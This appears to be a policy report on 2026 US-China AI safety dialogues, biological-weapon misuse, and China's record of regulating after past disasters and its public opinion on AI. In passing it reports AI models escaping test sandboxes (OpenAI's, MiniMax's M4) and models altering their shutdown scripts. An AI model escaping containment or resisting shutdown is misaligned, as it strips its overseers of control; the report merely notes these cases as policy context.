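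### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). China's account came five days later, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). He talked about human progress and common welfare, but didn't mention a protocol or non-state actors.

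Washington chose Bessent for the talks. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint said China's likely lead was Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade with the United States, with Ding Xuexiang as an alternative. Ding coordinates technology policy, so picking him would have suggested that Beijing saw the talks as a technology matter separate from trade.

Beijing chose He, who met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September for talks on trade and AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reprinted Xinhua's account, which mentioned AI in the headline but gave it only one sentence, at the end. Bessent also gave reporters little detail, saying that the two sides would meet again, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

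Xi and Trump met in Washington on 24 September. Two days later Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the results:

- a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November
- a communication channel for AI-related incidents

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and claimed that Xi had agreed to use it too, according to Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text used "AI". The difference is small, but it is a reason not to rely on one government's account of what both agreed.

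Nobody has explained publicly how the incident channel will work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was not public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. An incident could be a model that breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July, or a user whom a company catches designing a pathogen. Reporting the model would embarrass a developer, but reporting the user might require one government to give the other a suspect's name, which is a much bigger step.

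The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced a more specific agreement that military AI decisions should involve humans. He first said it covered "any military decisions" and later any "major military operation", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The difference matters greatly to an army that wants autonomous drones. If the wider version is right, China has accepted more than it did in Lima. But Xinhua presented human control as Xi's request to both countries, so the Chinese commitment is still uncertain.

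Neither side is known to have published results from a separate November round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Were biological and chemical weapons on the agenda?

Misuse by non-state actors was on the American agenda from the start. Biological and chemical misuse may have come up as part of that topic, but the public record doesn't confirm it.

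By September the Americans were describing a different priority. Reuters reported that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information (Deccan Chronicle, *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, 2026). Bessent said he expected to discuss both open-weight and closed models (Curi and Caputo, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). That discussion would be the natural place to raise biological and chemical weapons.

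Bessent came closest to a useful commitment on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Even a private exchange could give Chinese regulators methods to copy. But Bessent was describing what he hoped a meeting would produce, and no Chinese official is known to have said the same.

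### The dialogue with Britain

China and Britain held their first government dialogue on AI in May 2025, and little about it is public. The two governments aren't known to have announced a joint test or any position on weapons.

Britain has some advantages as a partner. Its AI Security Institute already tests models for dangerous biological and chemical capabilities, and Britain has much less power than the United States over China's supply of chips, so it has less to quarrel with China about. But Chinese officials would probably assume that whatever they told British testers would reach the Americans, because Britain and the United States share intelligence closely.

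### Why terrorism should be the easiest subject

Neither China nor the United States wants terrorists to have biological or chemical weapons, and an epidemic that began in one country could easily reach the other. In 2004 both voted for UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which legally requires all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. Complying wouldn't require either country to open a military laboratory to outsiders.

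The danger is also less hypothetical now that officials have actual cases to discuss. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic documented, for the first time, misuse of its models that could support the development of biological weapons. Google reported one user who had tried to create a guide to making such a weapon. Neither report means that anyone came close to an attack.

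Experts in unofficial talks already agree on a good deal. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in one such series on AI and national security, discussed shared concerns about AI-enabled biological and cyber risks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). The Tsinghua scholars who proposed matching American and Chinese safeguards had already taken part in similar meetings.

The incentives to cooperate look better for removing dangerous biological data from open models than for a general slowdown of AI. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that removing the data is a burden of 1 unit for each country. If only one country does it, terrorists can download the other's models, so the expected harm to each country falls by just 0.5 and the country that acted ends up 0.5 worse off. If both act, the expected harm to each falls by 3, so each ends up 2 better off. A government that broke the deal would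 avoid the burden but lose most of the protection, leaving it only 0.5 better off. Each country therefore does better by keeping the deal, provided that it trusts the other to act. In a slowdown, by contrast, the country that cheats takes the lead.

The deal's weak point is the burden the safeguard could place on China, whose companies depend on open release more than American ones do. If the safeguard set China back 4 units, China would lose from the deal even if the US complied fully. Filtering the training data might be a small enough burden, as Moonshot's removal of hacking data from its newest model suggests, but keeping the models themselves out of strangers' hands would be too large a one. Yet in May Bessent said, as quoted by Semafor, that he wanted to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Taken literally, this would end the open release of China's best models,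 which Xi publicly encouraged two months later.

The governments also disagree about who counts as a terrorist. In 2020 the United States took the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, off one of its terrorist lists, and Beijing objected angrily. Exchanging test methods would be a better place to begin than exchanging suspects' names, which would immediately raise this dispute.

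### Chips and distrust

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its controls on AI chips, including China's access to chips in overseas data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new curbs could test the détente between the two countries. Bessent insisted that competition wouldn't affect the understanding on military AI, and he may be right, since that promise requires little of either side. Under a deal on open models, Chinese companies would have to give up an advantage while the United States withheld the chips they need to compete in other ways. Beijing isn't known to have made access to chips a formal condition for cooperation on safety, but it brought up US restrictions in Geneva, and its negotiators have good reason to do so again.

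Each government also sees the other's AI as a threat. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said people were using them in cyberattacks. Two months earlier, China's minister of state security had made much the same complaint about American models.

Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative thinks the contest over AI could change how Beijing judges American intentions on biological weapons. Prominent Americans want to deny China a technology that, by some of their own estimates, has a 10% to 25% chance of ending humanity. Chinese leaders might see this as a threat despite any reassurances, and suspicion in one area of a rivalry tends to spread to others. A government that came to expect the worst might want biological weapons, or at least more secret defences against them.

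Paxton offers this as a possibility, and there's no public evidence that it has happened in China. His argument does show a limit of the talks, because officials can agree about terrorists and still make each other more afraid of state weapons if the rest of the relationship is about keeping one side behind.

### Mismatched officials

Bessent and He know each other from the trade talks, which helps when something needs a quick decision, but they are an unusual choice to handle virology. A useful agreement on biological misuse would need people who can write a test and others who can make companies take it. In China these two groups work in separate bodies, and neither led the AI talks.

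The arrangement has one advantage over the Geneva talks, where neither delegation had a leader of cabinet rank, because a vice premier outranks every ministry that would have to carry out a deal. But the same talks also cover tariffs and rare earths, so either side may be tempted to trade concessions on AI for gains on other issues.

### What a test gives away

In joint safety testing, the questions would reveal what the tester knows about making weapons and which steps it considers hard. The results would also show how capable the model is and which attacks get past its safeguards.

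*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former US officials who said that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That prospect would give Chinese security officials a good reason to disclose as little as possible.

The fear makes more sense for unreleased models than for open ones. Americans can already download and test China's open models, so Beijing would lose little by discussing them. It would risk more by discussing unreleased models, as would the United States, whose best systems are closed. The two governments could avoid much of this risk by agreeing on a testing method and then each testing its own models. They would have to trust each other's results, except those for open models, which anyone could check.

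### Who needs the talks more?

Each side tells its public that the other sought talks out of weakness. Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because America was ahead. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators argued before the September summit that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected further American curbs, which came within two months.

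Academic and independent assessments are less boastful. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asked whether the leaders could get from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and a lasting dialogue. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw "uncertain promise" in the new channels. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argued for regular contact so that officials wouldn't be talking for the first time during an emergency. American opinion doesn't divide neatly by party. Semafor found some people who valued a channel without trusting China, and others who thought dialogue could backfire.

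Xi has been more willing than Trump to call publicly for cooperation on AI safety. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The contrast makes Beijing look more cooperative, as does American opposition to a biological weapons protocol. Xi can call for coordination knowing that Trump is unlikely to ask for anything that would slow Chinese companies down.

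China could test Washington's interest without giving up much by proposing that each country check its own open models for biological and chemical uplift before release, using a shared method. It would be asking for something Bessent has already said he wants. China is not known to have made such a proposal.

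## What past disasters show about when Beijing acts

During the SARS and COVID-19 epidemics, the Chinese government issued binding rules within three weeks of publicly admitting the problem. After the Tianjin chemical explosion and the birth of the first gene-edited babies, it took more than two years to do so. In each case officials had to weigh safety against another goal, so the delays give some idea of which dangers worry Beijing and which it tolerates. The sample is small, and it leaves out hazards that officials dealt with so quietly that they were forgotten.

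### SARS and the laboratory leaks

SARS, a new and often fatal form of pneumonia, appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. In January 2003 provincial experts wrote a report on it, which the authorities classified as top secret. On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, said that China was safe and Beijing had only 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, then told foreign journalists that a single Beijing hospital had 60. On 20 April the city's official count jumped from 37 to 339, and the leadership dismissed Zhang and the mayor.

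Nineteen days later, the State Council issued a regulation on public health emergencies. It gave provinces one hour to report a serious outbreak to the health ministry and threatened to punish officials who hid one. By then the Party had disciplined more than 100 officials over SARS, which killed 349 people in mainland China.

In spring 2004 two researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS at work, in separate incidents. Laboratory workers in Singapore and Taiwan had also caught it at work a few months earlier, so the danger was well known. The Beijing staff had used an ordinary laboratory to handle virus they wrongly believed was inactive. Nine people fell ill, and the mother of one researcher died. The head of the national disease control centre resigned, and that November the State Council issued a regulation that sorted pathogens and laboratories by risk.

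So a fairly small accident was enough to produce a strict rule, but enforcement was less reliable. In the summer of 2019, a vaccine plant in Lanzhou used expired disinfectant, and bacteria in its exhaust infected more than 10,000 people with brucellosis, a disease people usually catch from livestock. The city took more than a year to reveal the full number of infections.

### The Tianjin explosion

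On 12 August 2015 a fire at a warehouse in the port of Tianjin set off about 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate. The explosions killed 173 people, most of them firefighters. The warehouse's owner, Ruihai International Logistics, had operated for months without a valid licence, and its yard was closer to blocks of flats than the rules allowed.

Courts convicted 49 people the following year, about half of them officials. China already had a regulation on hazardous chemicals, so the main failure was that local agencies hadn't enforced it. The transport ministry's new rule on dangerous goods in ports took effect in October 2017. In March 2019 another explosion, at a chemical plant in Jiangsu province, killed 78 people. Safety inspectors had listed 13 problems there a year earlier. The national law on hazardous chemicals came into force only in May 2026.

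### The gene-edited babies

He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had helped create twin girls with edited genes. Chinese scientists had edited non-viable human embryos in 2015, which started a worldwide debate about whether anyone should go further. Health ministry rules from 2003 already forbade editing embryos for reproduction, but they carried no serious penalty.

The website of the *People's Daily* first praised He Jiankui's embryo editing as a breakthrough, then deleted the article when scientists in China and abroad condemned him. The science ministry suspended his research within days. No law specifically covered what he had done, so the court jailed him for practising medicine illegally. The new Civil Code, in force from January 2021, required research on human genes and embryos to respect law and ethics. Two months later, implanting an edited embryo became a crime punishable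 by up to seven years in prison.

### COVID-19

Doctors in Wuhan noticed an unusual pneumonia in December 2019, and the city announced 27 cases on the last day of the year. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. After SARS, China had built an online system for hospitals to report outbreaks directly to Beijing, but Wuhan officials discouraged them from using it.

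National leaders also delayed. On 14 January 2020 the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a private teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. The public did not learn that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. That day the commission also ordered the controls it normally reserves for plague and cholera, and Wuhan went into lockdown three days later. In February the legislature banned the eating of wild animals, and the Party replaced its secretaries in Wuhan and Hubei province.

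Li died of the disease on 7 February, which caused an outpouring of anger online. The police later withdrew the reprimand. A sensible response to what happened to Li came more than five years later, in a revised law on infectious diseases that took effect in September 2025. Under that law, people who report a suspected outbreak aren't liable if investigators find that there was none.

### The OpenClaw alarm

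OpenClaw, an AI agent built by an Austrian programmer, can send emails and find appointments from a user's own device. In early 2026, thousands of Chinese people, including retirees and housewives, queued outside technology companies to have engineers install it, according to the magazine Asterisk. No known disaster followed, but officials worried that the agent might leak data.

The industry ministry issued its first alert about OpenClaw on 5 February. About five weeks later, government agencies and state companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing it on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported that some employees had to tell their superiors if they already had it. For some, the ban also covered personal phones that used the company's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb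 use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* noted that the central bank also warned about AI in finance.

At the same time, local governments were planning subsidised offices and start-up grants for OpenClaw businesses, according to Domino Theory. The national rules for everyone outside the state sector were mild:

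- TC260 consulted on a voluntary guide to safe use from 31 March to 15 April (Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents*).
- Three agencies issued guidelines on 8 May to promote the "standardized application and innovative development" of agents (Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026)).
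- In June the first national standard for connecting agents gave them "digital ID cards". Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, described its aims as lower costs and better security, so that more companies would adopt agents.
- In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei and Alibaba, signed a voluntary pact whose eight measures range from security to faster use of agents in industry (ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026)).

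### How long the rules took

| Hazard | Starting point | New binding rule | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | Beijing admits the scale, 20 April 2003 | Health emergencies regulation, 9 May 2003 | 19 days, or about 6 months from the first case |
| SARS laboratory leaks | April 2004 | Pathogen laboratory regulation, November 2004 | About 7 months |
| Tianjin explosion | 12 August 2015 | Port rule, October 2017; national law, May 2026 | 26 months; almost 11 years |
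| Gene-edited babies | November 2018 | Civil Code, January 2021; new crime, March 2021 | 25 months; 27 months |
| COVID-19 | Wuhan's announcement, 31 December 2019 | Order on disease controls, 20 January 2020 | 20 days |
| OpenClaw | First alert, 5 February 2026 | Notices to state bodies, March 2026; none known for developers | About 5 weeks; 10 months so far |
| Generative AI, with no disaster | ChatGPT's launch, 30 November 2022 | Interim measures, August 2023 | 8½ months |

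SARS and COVID-19 were still spreading when the government acted, whereas the explosion was over and the twins had already been born. Ministries can also issue orders faster than the legislature can pass laws. The short intervals for the two epidemics therefore don't prove that Beijing cared more about disease than about chemicals. Those intervals are also counted from an official admission, which makes the government look faster than it was.

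### Rules made before any disaster

Beijing sometimes acts before a disaster. Carnegie Endowment (2023) described China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and generative AI as some of the world's first binding national regulations on AI. The generative AI measures took effect less than nine months after the launch of ChatGPT, which OpenAI didn't offer in China. Some senior scientists had also begun to worry about more extreme risks without an accident to prompt them. Carnegie Endowment (2024) cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence co-written by Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory.

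The rules on AI companions are a more recent example of Beijing acting on harms that were still mostly hypothetical in China. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling customised humanlike agents in popular products before the rules took effect in July.

But these early rules deal mainly with what people see and say online, which the Party has always wanted to control. According to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), the labelling of AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors led to tougher enforcement in 2026.

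Two other cases are harder to explain by censorship. The first draft of the Biosecurity Law reached the legislature in October 2019, two months before the Wuhan outbreak, although the pandemic later made it more urgent. In March 2011, five days after the Fukushima nuclear accident began in Japan, China responded by suspending approvals for new nuclear plants until October 2012, even though nuclear power was one of the government's favoured industries.

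### Six explanations for the delays

If Beijing mainly fears social disorder, it should act fastest when a danger could cause panic or turn people against the Party. Its responses to both epidemics fit this explanation, as do its early rules on online content. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026) reports that contacts close to Chinese regulators at the Shanghai AI conference described "safety" mainly as security and control of information. The case of the gene-edited babies fits poorly, since it outraged scientists but didn't threaten unrest. Tianjin also fits poorly, because residents protested and got compensation for their damaged flats, but the national law came a decade later.

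A government that puts growth first would probably be slow to burden a useful industry. Beijing's handling of the chemical industry fits that pattern, and its handling of OpenClaw fits it well. Graylin and colleagues write that superiors judge local leaders on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. A mayor can gain on the first three by subsidising agents, while any harm may fall on other cities. PolicyCN reports a national target of more than 70% uptake of agents and smart devices by 2027. But the government doesn't always put growth first. It accepted enormous economic losses to suppress COVID-19 for almost three years, and it suspended nuclear approvals for 19 months after Fukushima.

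Rivalry with the United States had little to do with how China handled SARS, Tianjin or He Jiankui. It mattered more for COVID-19, where it hardened the dispute over the virus's origin, and it matters most for AI, where a country that slows down alone may fall behind. Several people told Graylin and colleagues in Shanghai that American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power use less of it for testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible. The subtitle of *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, by the blogger Joe, says the opposite, that chip restrictions may make an AI disaster less likely. Both could be true, since a laboratory with fewer chips may build a weaker model and also test it less.

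Beijing's wish to look like a responsible power fits the gene-editing case best. He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies just before an international summit on the subject in Hong Kong, and officials moved against him while the world's geneticists were watching. Foreign pressure also helped end the SARS cover-up. But the same motive can lead a government to hide a failure, as China's did for months in 2003. The motive is also weaker when foreigners want access as well as assurances, as when China refused a second investigation in Wuhan.

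Chinese officials may also believe that the state can contain whatever it licenses. After the 2004 leaks, they graded and approved laboratories, and the country built more of them. Licensed research on gene editing continued after He's conviction. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes the approach to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way". Many Chinese experts think that people can always restrain an agent by limiting its computing power, credit and access, or by shutting it down. They consider American scenarios of runaway agents unrealistic because these assume unlimited resources and permissions.

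This belief is reasonable for an agent on a company's own servers, but the Tianjin explosion shows that licensing can fail in practice. Ruihai's warehouse exploded even though the company had obtained approvals from several agencies, some of them through corrupt officials. TC260 has also cited reports of models that altered their shutdown scripts.

Finally, officials may hide bad news from one another. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley made a version of this argument in *Foreign Affairs*. In the extract CNAS published as *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), they blame the Chernobyl disaster on poor safety measures made worse by "authoritarian crisis bungling", and suggest that China's haste over AI could invite something similar. SARS, the first weeks of COVID-19 and the Lanzhou leak all fit this explanation well. But in mid-January 2020 the national health authorities already knew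 enough to warn the provinces and still didn't tell the public, so better reporting among officials wouldn't have solved the problem alone.

Chinese agencies competed to issue warnings about OpenClaw. The Ministry of State Security's "safe lobster farming manual", a joking reference to the software's mascot, got more than 1 million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. The agencies may have been so open because no Chinese official had approved OpenClaw, so nobody would take the blame for its flaws. If so, Beijing would hear about a dangerous foreign model sooner than about one from a national champion. MiniMax's account of how its own M4 model escaped a sandbox is a counterexample, though it came from a company, not an official.

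Fear of disorder explains most of the government's fast responses to past disasters, and the desire for economic growth explains most of the slow ones. Concealment delayed the start of some responses. Current AI policy best fits a desire for growth and confidence that the government can contain any harm. Misuse of AI for biological weapons has so far caused no public panic in China and no scandal involving a Chinese scientist. Based on past cases, we expect the government to be slow to regulate it, even if some officials are sincerely worried.

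### What the Chinese public thinks

A government that fears disorder has more reason to act on a danger that already worries the public. In surveys, Chinese people are unusually positive about AI. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans.

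The most detailed survey of catastrophic risk covers a very select group. In April 2024 Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. The main results were:

| Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|
| "AI will do more good than harm for society" | 80% agreed, 7.5% disagreed |
| "AI should be regulated by the Chinese government" | 85.3% agreed, 6% disagreed |
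| Would you support a worldwide pause of at least six months on large-scale AI systems? | 35.2% in favour, 43.3% against |
| How worried are you that machines with AI could eventually threaten the human race? | 17.3% saw a possible threat of extinction, 63.7% did not |
| "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States" | 25.7% agreed, 60.7% disagreed |

The students ranked misaligned AI below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics as a likely cause of human extinction. But when they had to choose the most worrying AI risk, existential risk came second in first-choice votes, behind surveillance and loss of privacy. The published list of options didn't include terrorists using AI to make weapons, so the survey didn't measure concern about the risk that TC260 describes in most detail.

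Small changes in a poll's wording can greatly change its results. Corvino and Li cite a Chinese poll in which 27.4% supported a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but only 5.65% supported a pause on all large models. In the same poll, 90.81% wanted a mandatory ethics and safety framework for models used in social services. An official could cite this poll as evidence that the public wants strict rules, or that it rejects a slowdown.

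*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compares people in China and Germany, reports a much higher risk score for misuse. Every Chinese respondent who rated the statement that criminals could misuse AI gave it the highest possible risk score. Unanimous ratings usually mean that very few people answered, so this is only weak evidence that ordinary people worry more about criminals than about rogue machines.

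In a larger survey, *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, about six military uses of AI. Lethal force without human control was the least popular use in every country. Xi's position that people should stay in charge is therefore likely to be popular in China, at least for weapons.

### What AI researchers worry about

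*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey that asked 4,260 researchers around the world, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use. Malicious use includes fraud and many other things as well as weapons, and someone who named fraud might still have been quite worried about extinction.

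About 8% of the respondents who gave a country, roughly 300 people, worked in China. The headline figures combine all countries, so they are only a rough guide to what Chinese researchers think. The survey was in English and went to people who had published papers in English, which leaves out many engineers at Chinese companies.

### Why Chinese polls are hard to read

People in China have reason to be careful about what they tell a pollster. Corvino and Li kept the answers anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid. Agreeing that the government should regulate AI is also the safe answer. Caution may have had only a small effect on that question, since most Americans also support regulation in similar polls.

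Wang argues that the bigger problem is the limits on what people hear. Censors deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua law professor who criticised state surveillance, and China has no independent groups that could turn private worries into a campaign. Complaints about scams and lost jobs still circulate, however. Soo (2018) reported in *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China* that the state broadcaster itself took part in a poll of 8,000 people in which 76.3% saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy.

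Asterisk suggests that even sincere optimism about AI may hide fear. Chinese state companies laid off tens of millions of workers in the 1990s, and many people concluded that anyone who missed the next big change would be left behind. Someone who thinks this way may call AI beneficial because refusing to use it seems dangerous. Both that person and an enthusiast could tell a pollster that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The polls are therefore decent evidence that few Chinese people want to stop AI, but weak evidence that people there feel safe.

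### When the first disaster could be very large

Acting after visible harm works well if the first accident is small. Suppose a hazard would cause ten accidents that kill 100 people each, and after the first one the government passes a rule that prevents 90% of later deaths. The total falls from 1,000 deaths to 190. Now suppose instead that the first accident kills 900 people and the second would kill 100. The same rule, again passed after the first accident, reduces the total only to 910.

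The damage from Tianjin and the laboratory leaks was local, and officials had time to learn from it. That might not be true of a biological attack. Delay is also more dangerous with anything that spreads. If infections double every six days, they grow about tenfold in 20 days, the time between Wuhan's announcement and the national order. Gittings (2024), in *China's Perception of Existential Risk*, notes that COVID-19 has reinforced predictions of even greater catastrophes.

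Defenders of the Chinese approach can argue that nobody can write good rules for a disaster that hasn't happened, and that strict early rules may address the wrong danger. They can also point out that the state can act on a huge scale once it decides to, as when it locked down Wuhan's 11 million people almost overnight. But a lockdown can only slow a disease that is already spreading, and the government can't recall an AI model that people have downloaded.

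A better defence is that Beijing can learn from small warnings and from other countries' disasters. It did so after Fukushima, and again in 2026, when foreign hacking incidents preceded its draft export controls on AI hacking tools. There are now early warnings in biology too, including the cases of possible weapons-related misuse that Anthropic reported in September 2026. No Chinese regulator is known to have required a test or safeguard in response.
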